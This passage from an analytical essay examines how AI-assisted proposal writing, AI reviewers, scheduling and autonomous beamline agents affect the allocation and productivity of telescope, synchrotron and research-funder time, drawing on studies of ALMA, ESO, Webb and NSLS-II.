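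Neither ranking predicted publications much better than chance. Ding and colleagues used a measure that would be 1 if all the papers came from the top-ranked proposal and would average 0.5 if the ranking were random. The experts' ranking scored 0.47 for the small-angle scattering instrument and 0.51 for the powder diffractometer, and the language model's scored 0.48 and 0.54.

This result is limited evidence against peer review, because only accepted proposals can lead to papers. Height may not predict who scores the most among professional basketball players, but it strongly affects who becomes a professional. Similarly, reviewers may be good at rejecting weak proposals and bad at ranking strong ones. Paper counts also don't distinguish a routine measurement from an important discovery. Still, more applicants would force committees to choose between strong proposals, which seems to be the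 hardest choice.

### When extra proposals make the choice worse

The selection model assumes that extra proposals contain independent ideas. If nine more teams propose each existing observation, the committee has ten times as many proposals but no new ideas, so the gain is zero. If a tenfold increase in proposals brings only three times as many distinct ideas, the gain under perfect review is 0.47 standard deviations instead of 0.91.

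AI may well make ideas more alike. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied about 5,700 confidential applications from two American universities to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), along with about 131,000 public awards. They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or revised, and measured how much its content differed from projects the same agency had recently funded. They mainly tested whether the same researcher's more AI-assisted proposals were also more conventional.

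Going from low to high AI use was associated with a drop in distinctiveness of about 5 percentile points among NSF awards and about 4 among NIH awards. Wording does not seem to explain the drop, since having a language model rewrite old abstracts barely changed their measured distinctiveness. But researchers may use AI more for their routine proposals, and Qian and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the difference. A shift of 5 points also leaves proposals far from being duplicates. The overlap could grow if AI supplied the ideas as well as the prose, especially if most applicants used the same few models.

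The selection model also assumes that the extra proposals are as good on average as the old ones. If they are worse, and review is noisy, adding them can lower the average quality of accepted proposals. Suppose review scores have a correlation of 0.5 with quality and the committee accepts 1 in 10 proposals. The average accepted proposal is then 0.88 standard deviations above the original average. If nine times as many new proposals are added, and they are one standard deviation worse on average with the same amount of error in their scores, the committee accepts only 1 in 100, but the average accepted proposal falls to 0.59 standard deviations above the original average. Nearly three-quarters of the places go to the new proposals, and many of those accepted are mediocre ones that got lucky scores.

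So far, reviewers at one large funder have not seen average quality fall. Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026) reports that the share of applications for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships below the quality threshold dropped from 20 per cent in 2018 to 5 per cent in 2025. Applications rose by 142 per cent between 2022 and 2025.

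We would also expect this if AI had made weak proposals look better. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that a coherent work plan used to indicate serious preparation, but no longer does when anyone can generate one. *FundingClaw* (2026), a system of AI agents that writes whole grant proposals, comes with a scoring scheme that rewards a proposal for listing two to four innovations, matching each to a gap in earlier research and including formulas. Good proposals may well have all of these features, but a language model can add them to bad proposals too.

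A moderate loss of accuracy would be enough to cancel the benefit of more applicants. A committee that accepts 1 in 10 with a correlation of 0.5 does as well as one that accepts 1 in 100 with a correlation of 0.33. If AI-written polish reduced the correlation below 0.33, the facility would get worse projects despite having ten times as many to choose from.

Assuming a normal distribution, by contrast, may understate the gain. Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution, whereas a few discoveries may be worth more than hundreds of ordinary results. Suppose that project values follow a power law in which doubling any threshold of value leaves a quarter as many projects above it. With perfect review, accepting 1 in 100 proposals instead of 1 in 10 then makes the average accepted project more than three times as valuable. This is the best argument that extra applicants could matter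 a lot even with fixed hours. But it requires reviewers to recognise the exceptional proposals, and an unusual idea seems likely to get the best rank from one reviewer and the worst from another.

### How much of the growth comes from AI

ALMA's submissions, not counting the largest programmes, nearly doubled from 919 in 2011 to 1,818 in 2018, before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. They then fell slightly, from 1,707 in 2022 to 1,595 in 2025, as AI writing tools were spreading. So demand can grow quickly without AI, and AI does not necessarily lead to more proposals, although ALMA did report a record number in 2026.

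Universe Today suggests that astronomers think of more uses for Webb as they get to know the telescope. This was probably the main cause of the early growth in proposals. The recent growth is harder to explain that way, and astronomers have been putting their names to more proposals each.

Applications to research funders have also grown, by an average of 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025 at twelve funders around the world. According to Times Higher Education, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who led the analysis, say they cannot yet establish how much AI contributed.

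Surveys and text analysis show that many applicants use AI, but they don't show how many extra proposals result. Nazari, Jerabkova and Patat (2025) surveyed about 2,300 astronomers who had led proposals for ESO telescopes and received 827 replies. About 23 per cent of respondents used AI to draft proposals, from 18 per cent of faculty to 33 per cent of PhD students. Most of these users wanted to make their text clearer, and only two mentioned having AI write the whole proposal, including suggestions for the scientific idea. About 10 per cent of the AI users thought their success rate had improved.

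These figures are probably out of date, because AI models have become far more capable since the survey. *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026) gives a newer estimate for Japan. Its classifier labelled about 20 per cent of the abstracts of government-funded projects from the 2026 financial year as AI-generated, but only about 10 per cent in mathematics and the physical sciences.

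Submitting many AI-written proposals may not work well. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz note, "anecdotally", that the researchers who submitted the most proposals for Webb's Cycle 5 had none accepted. They make this remark in a passage about generative AI, but do not say that these researchers used it. The evidence is also weak, since they don't give the number of researchers or proposals. Someone who submitted ten proposals, each with the average acceptance rate of 8.9 per cent, would have a 39 per cent chance of having none accepted.

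AI assistance may help more with grants. Qian and colleagues found that going from low to high AI use in applications was associated with a 4-percentage-point higher chance of success at NIH, but with no clear difference at NSF. The NIH awards with more AI use also led to about 5 per cent more papers, though not clearly to more highly cited ones. They suggest that AI has so far sped up how researchers describe their work more than how they carry it out. If the same is true at telescopes and beamlines, applications will increase before researchers get better at using the time.

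### AI as a reviewer

AI can also help committees cope with the extra proposals very cheaply. Ding and colleagues estimate that a human review costs about $55, while a language model can compare two proposals for less than half a cent. Comparing every pair in a batch of 70 proposals would cost about $11, while one human review of each would cost about $3,800. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of proposals, so comparing every pair among 700 would cost about $1,100, still only about 3 per cent of the cost of human review.

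Automated reviews are useful only if they are accurate, and early results were poor. In one of the first experiments, ESO had ChatGPT rewrite the scientific case of five real proposals to make it more appealing to astronomers, then compared the grades of the two versions (Jerabkova, Boffin and colleagues, 2024, *Scientific text analysis with robots applied to observatory proposals*). The versions of ChatGPT available then were little help with either rewriting or grading. The experiment is mostly of historical interest because it covered only five proposals and used models that are now several generations old.

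In *AstroReview*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) built a system in which several AI agents review a telescope proposal and another combines their verdicts. They tested it on 13,411 abstracts of accepted Hubble proposals. Observatories keep rejected proposals confidential, so the researchers made substitutes for them by deleting and shuffling sentences in the accepted abstracts and replacing specific details with vague ones.

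The full system accepted 87 per cent of the real abstracts, but it also accepted 53 per cent of the damaged ones. A system that lenient would be useless for a telescope that can accept only one proposal in 12. Wang and colleagues point out that the damaged abstracts still described good science, so the test may have been unfair. Even so, quoting the 87 per cent figure alone could mislead.

They also had an AI writing agent revise abstracts in response to the AI reviewer's comments. After one round of revision, the share the reviewer accepted rose from about 33 to 99 per cent. The same language model, Qwen-2.5-72B, wrote the revisions and judged them, and no astronomer checked whether the proposals had improved. If an observatory screened proposals with a publicly available model, applicants could revise their proposals with the same model until they passed, and the screen would remove almost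 nothing.

Newer models have a related bias. In *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues had one human expert and three AI models each write a one-page plan for each of eight research projects. Four human reviewers, who did not know who wrote each plan, gave the human and AI plans almost identical average scores, 3.52 and 3.51 out of 5. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5 scored the AI plans about one point higher than the human ones, and correctly identified every plan as human or AI. With only 32 plans, the exact numbers don't mean much, but a one-point preference is large and would push applicants to let AI write their proposals.

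Matching proposals with reviewers is a safer job for AI. ALMA already uses machine learning to infer each reviewer's expertise from the proposals they have submitted. Tan, Clark and colleagues tested a system that could help synchrotrons do something similar in *Topic classification of synchrotron experiment proposals using the OpenAlex model* (2026). It assigned research topics to 5,384 ESRF experiments, mostly from their titles, summaries and references. Three experts checked the topics for 209 experiments. For 74 per cent of these, all three agreed that at least one topic was relevant, but the system's precision was only 56 per cent. Tan and colleagues recommend using it only if a person checks the results. The ESRF is considering having applicants choose from the suggested topics.

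### The cost of competing

Rejected proposals take up a lot of researchers' time. If a proposal takes two weeks to write and the facility in the resubmission example receives 300 submissions, researchers spend six weeks writing proposals for each project it accepts. With 700 submissions this rises to 14 weeks, and with 3,900 to 78 weeks. Some of that work is useful anyway, because planning an observation can improve the research or reveal that the idea won't work. But a year and a half of proposal writing per accepted project is very unlikely to be a good use of astronomers' time.

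AI could cut the time needed to write a given proposal, but applicants might still spend as much time competing overall. Economists study this with contest models, in which people work to win a prize. In a simple version, each applicant's chance of winning equals their share of the total work done by all applicants. If n identical applicants compete for a prize worth V, together they spend time worth V(n − 1)/n, which is half the value of the prize with two applicants and 90 per cent with ten. This total does not depend on how long each unit of work takes, so if AI halves that time, applicants do twice as much work and spend the same amount of time.

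Gross and Bergstrom (2019) used contest theory in *Contest Models Highlight Inherent Inefficiencies of Scientific Funding Competitions* to conclude that when a funder can support only a few proposals, the effort that goes into applications can be worth about as much as the research the funder pays for. Competition for facility time should work in much the same way. With AI, applicants may use computer time instead of their own, and the lost effort matters less if computer time is cheap. Reviewers at ESO can't save time this way unless ESO gives written consent for them to use AI tools on proposals.

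### How facilities and funders are changing the rules

The limited supply of willing reviewers has already forced changes in how proposals are reviewed. At ALMA, the expert panels grew from 49 reviewers in 2011 to 158 in 2019, each reading about 100 proposals. ALMA now asks applicants to review, so every extra proposal comes with an extra reviewer. About 1,100 people write about 16,000 reviews a cycle. According to Carpenter and Corvillón, the applicants' rankings show broadly the same patterns as the panels' did. Reviewers rated 10 per cent of a sample of one another's comments as low quality, and students' reviews were about as good as senior researchers'.

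Applicant review also adds work to each submission. A team that submits ten proposals must do 100 reviews, and ALMA rejects the proposal of anyone who fails to complete theirs. This extra work may be one reason ALMA's submissions stayed flat while other organisations reported sharp increases. If applicants secretly had AI do their reviews, however, they would avoid that work and the reviews would lose much of their value.

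After the first ranking, ALMA reviewers can read each other's comments and change their minds, but this second stage is optional and many skip it. ALMA's scientific advisers recommend making it mandatory, partly because applicants complain about contradictory comments (Sagawa (2026), in *ASAC March 2026 Report*).

STScI is making similar changes for Webb. For Cycle 6, it is sending most proposals for 20 to 50 hours to reviewers who grade separately, whereas previously a panel would have discussed the best of them. It has also warned that people who lead Cycle 6 proposals may have to review in Cycle 7 or find a colleague to do it. The telescope's users' committee met in May 2026, before the Cycle 6 call opened, and made recommendations on a hybrid version of applicant review and on the institute's generative AI policy, according to STScI's *The Report from the 20th JSTUC Meeting Is Now Available*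 (2026).

Limiting the number of submissions is a more direct solution. NIH allows each principal investigator six applications a year, as Griffin (2026) notes in *The AI Grant Writing Paradox*. A cap doesn't have to waste the ideas of extra AI researchers, because each team can choose among its ideas before applying. A team that could perfectly identify the best of ten ideas would submit one 1.54 standard deviations above its average. Teams are not impartial about their own ideas, but they know far more about them than a reviewer with many proposals to read, and they could run simulations or search archives before deciding. However, a cap per principal investigator would limit very little if every AI agent could lead a proposal.

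A partial lottery would also save effort. The committee would reject weak proposals and choose at random among the rest, so applicants would gain nothing from polishing a proposal that was already good enough. The loss in quality could be modest. If the correlation between scores and quality is 0.5, the top tenth of proposals by score average 0.88 standard deviations above the mean in quality, while a random draw from the top fifth averages 0.70. But applicants could improve their chances by submitting more proposals, so a lottery would also need a cap on submissions, particularly if AI can write an acceptable proposal in minutes.

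Some agencies are trying to keep AI-written applications out. Since 2025, NIH has refused to consider applications that AI has substantially developed, but Rees and Wilsdon call such bans impossible to enforce. They want funders to judge researchers more on their past and current work, using AI to help compare their records. That would make AI-written prose matter less, but it would also favour established researchers and conflict with the practice at Webb and ALMA of hiding applicants' names so that reviewers concentrate on the science.

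Since October 2026, UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, has been introducing measures that include limiting applications where it expects high demand, making more use of applicant review, and letting staff reject some applications before experts see them. It will also have AI assess old applications and compare the results with the human decisions. That will show whether AI agrees with past panels, which is easier to measure than whether either chose the best research. A stronger test would give facility time to a random sample of proposals that reviewers had ranked just below the cutoff and compare their results with those of proposals just above it.

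## What an hour of facility time yields

Bad weather comes close to a randomized trial of telescope time, because astronomers lose nights to clouds regardless of how good their projects are. In *Searching for Superstars*, Hill (2019) used the weather during sessions on ESO's Very Large Telescope (VLT) to test how much an astronomer's output depends on getting data.

Astronomers applied six months ahead for one or two nights of telescope time and flew to Chile, where some of them found cloud all night, according to MIT News' *Risk, failure, and living your life* (2018). Public records show who observed and what the weather was like, so Hill could compare the later papers and citations of astronomers who had clear skies with those of astronomers who didn't. Nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead, so the astronomers with clear skies should have been no more talented on average.

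A team can lose most of its data to one cloudy night. At the Keck Observatory in Hawaii, 38 per cent of nights lose more than three-quarters of their time to weather and 33 per cent lose less than a quarter, according to *AstroQ* (2025), a paper on telescope scheduling. The VLT is in a desert and probably loses fewer nights, but a team with only one or two nights can still end up with no data.

Hill found that good weather during telescope sessions increased publications and citations for novice astronomers, but found no effect on veterans. Committees also gave novices who had good weather more sessions afterwards. The gains faded after about four years, and good weather had no detectable effect on long-run output or on whether astronomers stayed in academia.

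This is probably because veterans have other things to work on. A veteran who loses a night probably has data from earlier nights, collaborators with their own data and several half-finished papers, while a PhD student may have planned a thesis around that one session. If so, veterans' output depends more on their working time than on their next night at the telescope. But they replace the lost night largely with data from other facility hours, so the result doesn't show that they could manage without telescopes. Counting papers also treats the paper they wrote instead as equal to the one they lost.

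Hill's results describe individual astronomers, and the effect on astronomy as a whole could be larger or smaller. A novice who catches up by winning another session takes it from another applicant, so the field does not recover the lost night. Likewise, when a lucky novice wins extra sessions later, other applicants' losses offset some of the gain.

The pandemic caused a much larger loss at ALMA, which took no new data for a year. *ALMA Publication Statistics* (Stoehr, Díaz Trigo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of papers still rose, though more slowly than before 2019, and reached a record 555 in 2024. Astronomers had a stock of earlier data to work through, and the growth since 2019 came from papers that used archived data. A longer closure would presumably have done more damage as the stock aged.

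### Research around two new synchrotrons

Opening a new facility adds thousands of hours of facility time at once. Economists have studied the effect at two synchrotrons, but it is hard to tell how much of the research they counted was new rather than moved from elsewhere.

Diamond, the British synchrotron, opened in Oxfordshire in January 2007. Helmers and Overman (2013), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, compared the research output of nearby areas with that of areas more than 175 kilometres away, before and after the opening. The government had originally planned to build Diamond at Daresbury, near Manchester, so they used the area around Daresbury to check whether existing research clusters were growing anyway. Output within 25 kilometres of Diamond rose by about six standard deviations, and they found no such effect further away.

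A rise of six standard deviations may not be a large number of papers, because these papers are rare and many areas publish few or none. Some of the rise was also inevitable, because researchers had published 347 papers from work at Diamond by December 2010, and none of them could have existed before it opened. The better evidence is that output also rose when Helmers and Overman counted only related papers that had not used the machine. They found these by searching for papers whose references overlapped most with those of the Diamond papers, so the sample may lean towards the same research groups.

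Much of this research could have moved to the area around Diamond from elsewhere in the country. Helmers and Overman measured where research happens, so a scientist who transfers from Manchester to Oxfordshire raises output near Diamond without adding to the national total. Daresbury's older synchrotron closed in August 2008, which could have lowered output there and made Diamond's effect look larger. Helmers and Overman used a third research cluster, in Newcastle, to separate the two effects. However, their method would miss any benefit that spread evenly across the country. Some scientists told them that without Diamond they would have used synchrotrons abroad, and others that they would have given up that line of research. Only the research that would have been given up is clearly new, and Helmers and Overman do not say how much of it there was.

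The Shanghai synchrotron opened to users in 2009. Yang, Zhou and Cao (2021), in *Modernizing the Chinese Way*, analysed 1.83 million papers by researchers in China from 1998 to 2015. They compared 117 disciplines that use the synchrotron with 135 that do not, such as mathematics and psychology. After the synchrotron opened, the number of papers in high-impact journals rose 43.5 per cent more in the disciplines that use it than in the others. The average impact factor of their journals (roughly, how often recent papers in a journal are cited) rose by 0.208, or 14 per cent.

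These figures cover only papers without foreign co-authors. Before 2009, Chinese researchers often had to travel abroad or work with foreign teams to use an advanced synchrotron. If a group did the same experiment in Shanghai and published it alone, the paper would count as a gain. The share of papers that used other synchrotrons fell after 2009, so some of the increase was probably research that moved from those facilities. Yang and colleagues also found no significant effect on journal impact in the life and medical sciences, although those fields received much of the beam time, which is hard to explain if hours alone were driving the increase.

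A new synchrotron also brings staff, money and a better beam, so neither study isolates the value of an hour. Both are reasonable evidence that a facility changes where scientists work and what they work on, but weaker evidence that it increases total research output by nearly as much as they measured.

### Papers per hour

The best measurements of output per hour come from ALMA. By the end of 2024 it had observed for the equivalent of 37,375 hours on its main array, and astronomers had published 4,190 papers using its data. That is 0.11 papers an hour, or about one every nine hours. The table gives Stoehr and colleagues' figures for some fields.

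| Field | Projects observed | Papers per hour | Citations per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet-forming disks | 704 | 0.15 | 6.8 |
| Active galaxies | 1,036 | 0.09 | 4.9 |
| The Sun | 37 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Galaxy evolution | 906 | 0.08 | 3.7 |
| Interstellar gas and star formation | 1,338 | 0.12 | 3.5 |
| Solar system | 135 | 0.11 | 2.8 |
| All fields | 4,929 | 0.11 | 4.2 |

Research on planet-forming disks averages nearly twice as many citations per hour of facility time as research on star formation, but about half as many disk projects receive time. At these average rates, moving 100 hours from star formation to disks would add 330 citations. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the difference in citation rates may be relevant to proposal review. However, there are several reasons to expect that an additional hour would not yield the average number of citations.

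Any extra hours go to proposals just below the cutoff. These should be worse than the average accepted proposal, though perhaps not by much, because reviewers' rankings predicted publications poorly at the Spallation Neutron Source.

The yield of an extra hour also depends on how much time a team already has. Among programmes that ESO staff carried out on a team's behalf, 39.5 per cent of the shortest (median 0.4 nights) had led to a paper when ESO checked, compared with 61.3 per cent of the longest (median 3.4 nights). The longest programmes therefore averaged 0.18 published programmes per night (0.613/3.4). But the three extra nights raised the chance of publication by only 22 percentage points, or 0.07 published programmes per extra night, less than half the average.

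That comparison undervalues long programmes, because it counts a programme as published whether the result is one modest paper or several important ones. At ALMA, very short programmes and programmes a thousand times longer earned about the same number of citations per hour. An extra hour can also be worth much more than the average hour, for instance if it provides the last exposure a team needs to publish.

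The number of papers also depends on how many people are available to analyse the data. Each of ALMA's regions has a fixed share of the observing time, but regions with more astronomers than their share of time would suggest also publish more than their share of papers. As Stoehr and colleagues put it, "data do not write papers, people write papers". Extra hours given to astronomers who are already busy will therefore yield fewer papers per hour than the average. If 10 per cent more hours led to 5 per cent more papers, for example, the extra hours would yield about one paper per 18 hours, half the average rate. An extra hour would yield more if there were many more researchers to use it.

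### Awarded time that leads to no paper

A substantial share of the time awarded at heavily oversubscribed telescopes never leads to a paper. In *The ESO Survey of Non-Publishing Programmes* (2017), Patat, Boffin and colleagues examined 2,716 high-priority programmes from October 2006 to March 2013 that had obtained at least some data. By April 2016, 1,278 of them had no refereed paper. ESO asked the lead astronomers why and received valid replies about 965 programmes.

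Some of those programmes had published after all, and many others were still in progress. Patat and colleagues estimated how many would publish in the end. Let f be the share of all programmes that will eventually publish, and C the share of those that have done so by the time of the survey. The share of unpublished programmes that are still in progress is then:

R = f(1 − C)/(1 − fC)

ESO's publication records gave a C of 0.78, and the replies gave an R of 0.396, which together imply that f is about 0.75. This estimate depends on astronomers telling the truth when they say they are still working on the data. To check this, Patat and colleagues used the formula to predict what share of programmes should already have published. The prediction, f × C, was 58.5 per cent, and the actual figure was 58.9 per cent, so the replies seem to be generally truthful.

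About a quarter of programmes, and a quarter of telescope time, will therefore never lead to a refereed paper. The share is about 40 per cent for programmes shorter than one night and 20 per cent of telescope time for those longer than three nights. The table shows the reasons astronomers gave. When an astronomer chose several, Patat and colleagues divided the reply equally among them.

| Reason | Share of replies |
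|---|---|
| Still working on the data | 23.7% |
| Data not good enough | 13.3% |
| Null or inconclusive result | 12.2% |
| Other | 12.2% |
| Had published a refereed paper | 10.6% |
| Not enough data | 9.9% |
| Lack of resources in the team | 9.7% |
| Published without peer review | 3.4% |
| Inadequate ESO software | 2.6% |
| No longer interesting | 2.3% |

Weather explains part of this. Visiting astronomers made 68 per cent of the complaints about data quality, probably because they had to observe on fixed nights, whereas staff can wait for suitable conditions. The most common explanation under "other" was that the project leader had left the field.

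ALMA's newer figures are similar. About 70 per cent of the projects it observed up to 2021 had led to a paper by the end of 2024, including 60 per cent that the original team had published. The figure for all projects, however recent, is 54 per cent. Sterzik, Dumas and colleagues found a lower figure, 44 per cent, for the VLT at a similar age in a 2015 analysis of 8,414 programmes.

ALMA teams now take much longer to publish. More than 75 per cent of teams from the first observing cycle published within three years of receiving their data, compared with about 30 per cent from Cycle 7, which began in 2019. Some of this decline is normal for a maturing observatory, since early users can publish almost anything they see with a new kind of telescope. Larger files do not seem to be the cause, because projects with far more data took about as long on average as small ones.

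ALMA also asks teams why they haven't published. Only 22 per cent replied. Of those, 38 per cent were preparing a paper and only 6 per cent said the data did not contain the science they had expected. This suggests that many unpublished datasets still contain useful results, though teams still working on a paper may have been more likely to reply.

### What more labour could recover

Researchers can be short of both telescope time and time to analyse the data they already have. In ESO's *How Productive is the Very Large Telescope?* (2018), Patat says that the observatory's users had grown from about 1,500 to 3,500, but apparently not fast enough to keep up with the data. Only about a quarter of applicants were getting time. The two shortages can occur together because observing time is free to the applicant, while turning the data into a paper can take years.

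The survey replies can be used to estimate roughly how much output more research labour would add without any new facility hours. Of the 965 replies, 110 were about programmes that had published and 339 about programmes still in progress. The other 516 were about programmes that will probably never publish, and lack of resources accounts for at most 69 of these, or 13 per cent. Since a quarter of all programmes never publish, enough labour to complete these projects would raise the share that publishes from 75 to about 78 per cent, which is 4 to 5 per cent more published programmes.

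A more generous estimate includes other reasons for not publishing that cheap labour might remove. Researchers could write up null results, replace inadequate software and finish projects before they lost interest. With these included, at most 45 per cent of the programmes that never publish could do so. That would raise the share of programmes that publish to about 86 per cent, and their number by about 15 per cent. Patat and colleagues suggest that the publication rate could improve by 10 to 15 per cent, but they also assume better scheduling at the telescope and a better balance between safe and risky projects.

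If every ALMA project led to a paper, the share of projects published would rise from 70 to 100 per cent, a 43 per cent increase in the number published. No amount of labour would achieve this, because some observations fail and some data are too poor or incomplete to use.

At the average yield, a gain of 5 to 15 per cent would be worth about as much to ESO as the same increase in telescope time. This is useful, especially as observatories cannot easily add nights, but it is a small gain from ten times as many researchers. The estimate covers only whether a programme publishes at all, so it leaves out better papers and further papers from the same data.

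Null results may be more valuable than their citation counts suggest. In *The Evaluation Gap in Astronomy* (2021), which draws on interviews with astronomers, a PhD student complains that others spend "tremendous amounts of research time" repeating attempts that have already failed. If some of these repeats also use telescope time, publishing the failures would free some of that time for other projects.

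More labour would also speed up publication. ALMA teams take a median of 2.1 years after receiving their data to publish their first paper. When ALMA tests a new observing mode, it gives the data to everyone at once, and the median time to a first paper is less than five months. These observations may be unusually easy to publish, and competition encourages people to hurry, but the figure shows that astronomers can work much faster. If ordinary projects became as fast, teams would publish more than a year and a half's worth of extra first papers as they cleared the backlog. After that, the number of first papers each year would again depend on how many projects ALMA observed and what share of them led to a paper.

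## Getting more results from each hour

The number of projects that a telescope or beamline completes in a year depends partly on how much of its time it spends taking data. The rest is lost to bad weather, faults and overheads, such as turning the telescope or changing the sample. Better scheduling can recover some of that time, but a well-run facility has little left to recover. Larger gains come from methods that make each measurement more useful or make some measurements unnecessary.

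### Where the time goes

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on the Mayall Telescope in Arizona, measures light from distant galaxies. Its control system records the instrument's status every second. The table gives figures from *Survey Operations for the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument* (2023) for moonless hours between May 2021 and June 2022, excluding a ten-week shutdown for new electronics.

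| Use of time | Share |
|---|---|
| Taking data | 66.2% |
| Overheads between exposures | 10.4% |
| Bad weather | 22.2% |
| Instrument faults | 1.4% |
| Telescope faults and other losses | 0.6% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because two problems can occur at once. DESI is rarely idle in good conditions. The weather figure includes some hours when nobody was trying to observe, but most of those hours fell on nights that had clouded over.

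A good synchrotron runs in any weather and rarely breaks down. NanoTerasu in Japan lost only 1.87 of its first 296 hours of user time, according to *Commissioning of a compact multibend achromat lattice* (2024). But staff also need some of the beam time. At a protein crystallography beamline at the National Synchrotron Light Source II (NSLS-II) in New York State, described in *AMX*, users get at least 75 per cent of the hours with beam. Staff use the rest to restart the beamline after long shutdowns and to test new equipment.

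Users then spend part of their share changing samples. The robot at AMX takes 35 seconds to swap crystals and can screen 384 in under 10 hours, according to *Structural biology at the National Synchrotron Light Source II*. That is less than 94 seconds per crystal, so swapping takes at least 37 per cent of the run. Centring and measuring the crystals takes the rest.

Even measuring time is not all productive. At the Linac Coherent Light Source, an X-ray laser in California, teams' samples of interest are often expensive and scarce, so it makes sense to measure dummy or control targets until the signal is stable (*A Multi-Scale Cognitive Interaction Model of Instrument Operations* (2024)).

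### The most that scheduling can add

Suppose that a share m of usable time already goes to measurement. A perfect schedule would raise that share to 1, so the largest possible gain is:

maximum gain = 1/m − 1

If a facility spends 80 per cent of its usable time taking data, perfect scheduling can increase its data-taking time by at most 25 per cent. Usable time excludes bad weather and faults. DESI was usable for 76.6 per cent of the moonless hours and took data for 66.2 per cent, which is 86 per cent of its usable time, so perfect scheduling could have added at most 16 per cent.

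DESI cannot get close to that ceiling because the order of its targets doesn't affect most of its overheads. It has to read out its detectors and move its optical fibres before each new field. In simulations, the telescope spent 3.1 per cent as much time turning as taking data. A simple preference for nearby fields cut this to 2.9 per cent, so even a perfect order would add less than 3 per cent more data-taking time.

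Some telescopes have more room for improvement. Tierras, a robotic telescope in Arizona that studies planets around other stars, spends about 61 per cent of its observing time on science exposures, so it could get at most about 64 per cent more exposure time from the same hours. On a typical night it spends about an hour turning between targets and another hour lining them up (*The Tierras Observatory* (2026)).

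Replacing human observers with software can also recover time. The Australian National University's 2.3-metre telescope ran automatically for six months in 2023. It spent more of each clear night on its targets than it had with human observers in earlier years, according to *Converting the ANU 2.3 telescope to fully automated operation* (2024). An observatory can make this gain only once, and many already have.

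The ceiling limits the hours of exposure, but some hours produce better data than others. Light from a target low in the sky passes through more air, so it arrives fainter and more blurred. DESI's planners estimate that the exposure time a target needs is proportional to X^1.75, where X is the thickness of air relative to looking straight up. At 42 degrees above the horizon, X is about 1.5, so the exposure has to be twice as long as it would be overhead. A scheduler that observes each target near its highest point can collect more useful data in the same number of hours. Good schedulers already do this. DESI also observes its faintest galaxies in the best conditions and brighter objects the rest of the time.

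### The AI scheduler on the Blanco telescope

In 2026 an AI system chose where to point the Víctor M. Blanco Telescope, a 4-metre telescope in Chile. The system completed two observing runs, one in spring and one in summer, according to Northwestern University's *First AI-driven telescope goes stargazing* (2026). *From Historical Schedules to On-Sky Control* (Hur, Drlica-Wagner and colleagues, 2026) explains how the system works and reports results from the night of 24 June.

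Researchers trained a neural network on about 64,000 past decisions from 553 nights of the Dark Energy Survey, which used the same telescope for six years. The inputs for each decision included the position of the telescope and the Moon, the brightness of the sky, the sharpness of recent images and the progress of the survey. The network learned to predict which of 6,080 patches of sky the telescope observed next, and through which of five filters. This method is called behaviour cloning, because the network imitates decisions without any explanation of what made them good.

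Hur and colleagues judged each exposure by how much it was worth relative to one of the same length in standard conditions:

t = η² × (0.9/w)² × (b₀/b)

Here η is the share of light that gets through the atmosphere, w is the width of a star's image in arcseconds, b is the brightness of the sky and b₀ is the brightness of a dark sky. If stars blur to 1.2 arcseconds instead of 0.9, for example, the exposure is worth only 56 per cent as much. Raising the average t by 10 per cent is equivalent to adding about 10 per cent to telescope time.

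In simulations of 67 past nights left out of the network's training data, its exposures were worth on average 6.9 per cent less than those in the original schedule, with an uncertainty of 3.4 points. It started each night level with the original and finished about 13 per cent behind. The network tended to choose short moves, so it often stayed with one region of sky as that region sank towards the horizon. Small errors then accumulated, because each one led to a situation less like those in the training data.

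On the real telescope, the system took 149 exposures in 5.2 hours, with an average t of 0.75. A simulation of the same hours also gave 0.75, which is good evidence that the simulator is reliable in fine weather. This comparison doesn't show how the original scheduler would have done that night.

Alex Drlica-Wagner, who co-led the project, called the system's performance "comparable to a human's ability". In simulations, it did slightly worse than a computer program that experts had designed for the survey. The simulations did not compare it with a person choosing targets by hand. A perfect imitation of the program would collect no more data than the telescope does already, but it would save people the work of designing and tuning a scheduler. The team plans to improve on the schedules the network copied by using reinforcement learning, in which the network learns from the results of its own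 choices. Any gain will probably be only a few per cent, because the expert-designed program leaves little room for improvement.

### Choosing the next measurement from the last

The ceiling applies when a facility makes the same measurements in less time, but an adaptive experiment can make fewer measurements. Suppose a scientist wants to know at which of 100 temperature settings a material changes its structure. Testing every setting takes 100 measurements, while starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time takes seven. Real experiments rarely gain this much, because measurements are noisy and a material may change more than once.

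Scientists often use a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth surface to the results so far, to choose what to measure next. For each unmeasured point x, it gives a predicted value μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). A common rule is to pick the point where μ(x) + κσ(x) is highest. Raising κ shifts measurements from areas that already look promising to unexplored ones.

In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had AI agents run experiments of this kind at NSLS-II under one scientist's direction. One agent controlled the beamline, another analysed the X-ray patterns and a third used Gaussian-process software to choose where to measure. In three sessions totalling more than 50 active hours, the agents mapped thin films of nanocrystals. They looked for the strongest signal, traced the boundary of a region and worked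 out which way tiny rods were pointing. The scientist could change the goal in plain language during a session.

The agents made errors, and 59 to 68 per cent of the corrections involved more than one participant. Luthra and colleagues mainly studied how people and agents divided the work, so their results are evidence that agents can run adaptive experiments for many hours, but not that they save a particular amount of beam time.

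Quick decisions matter more as measurements get shorter. At another NSLS-II beamline, AI agents and users could add measurements to the same queue, and each measurement took 30 seconds (*A modular framework for collaborative human-AI, multi-modal and multi-beamline synchrotron experiments* (2025)). If a person took two minutes to choose each new measurement, the beamline would be idle 80 per cent of the time.

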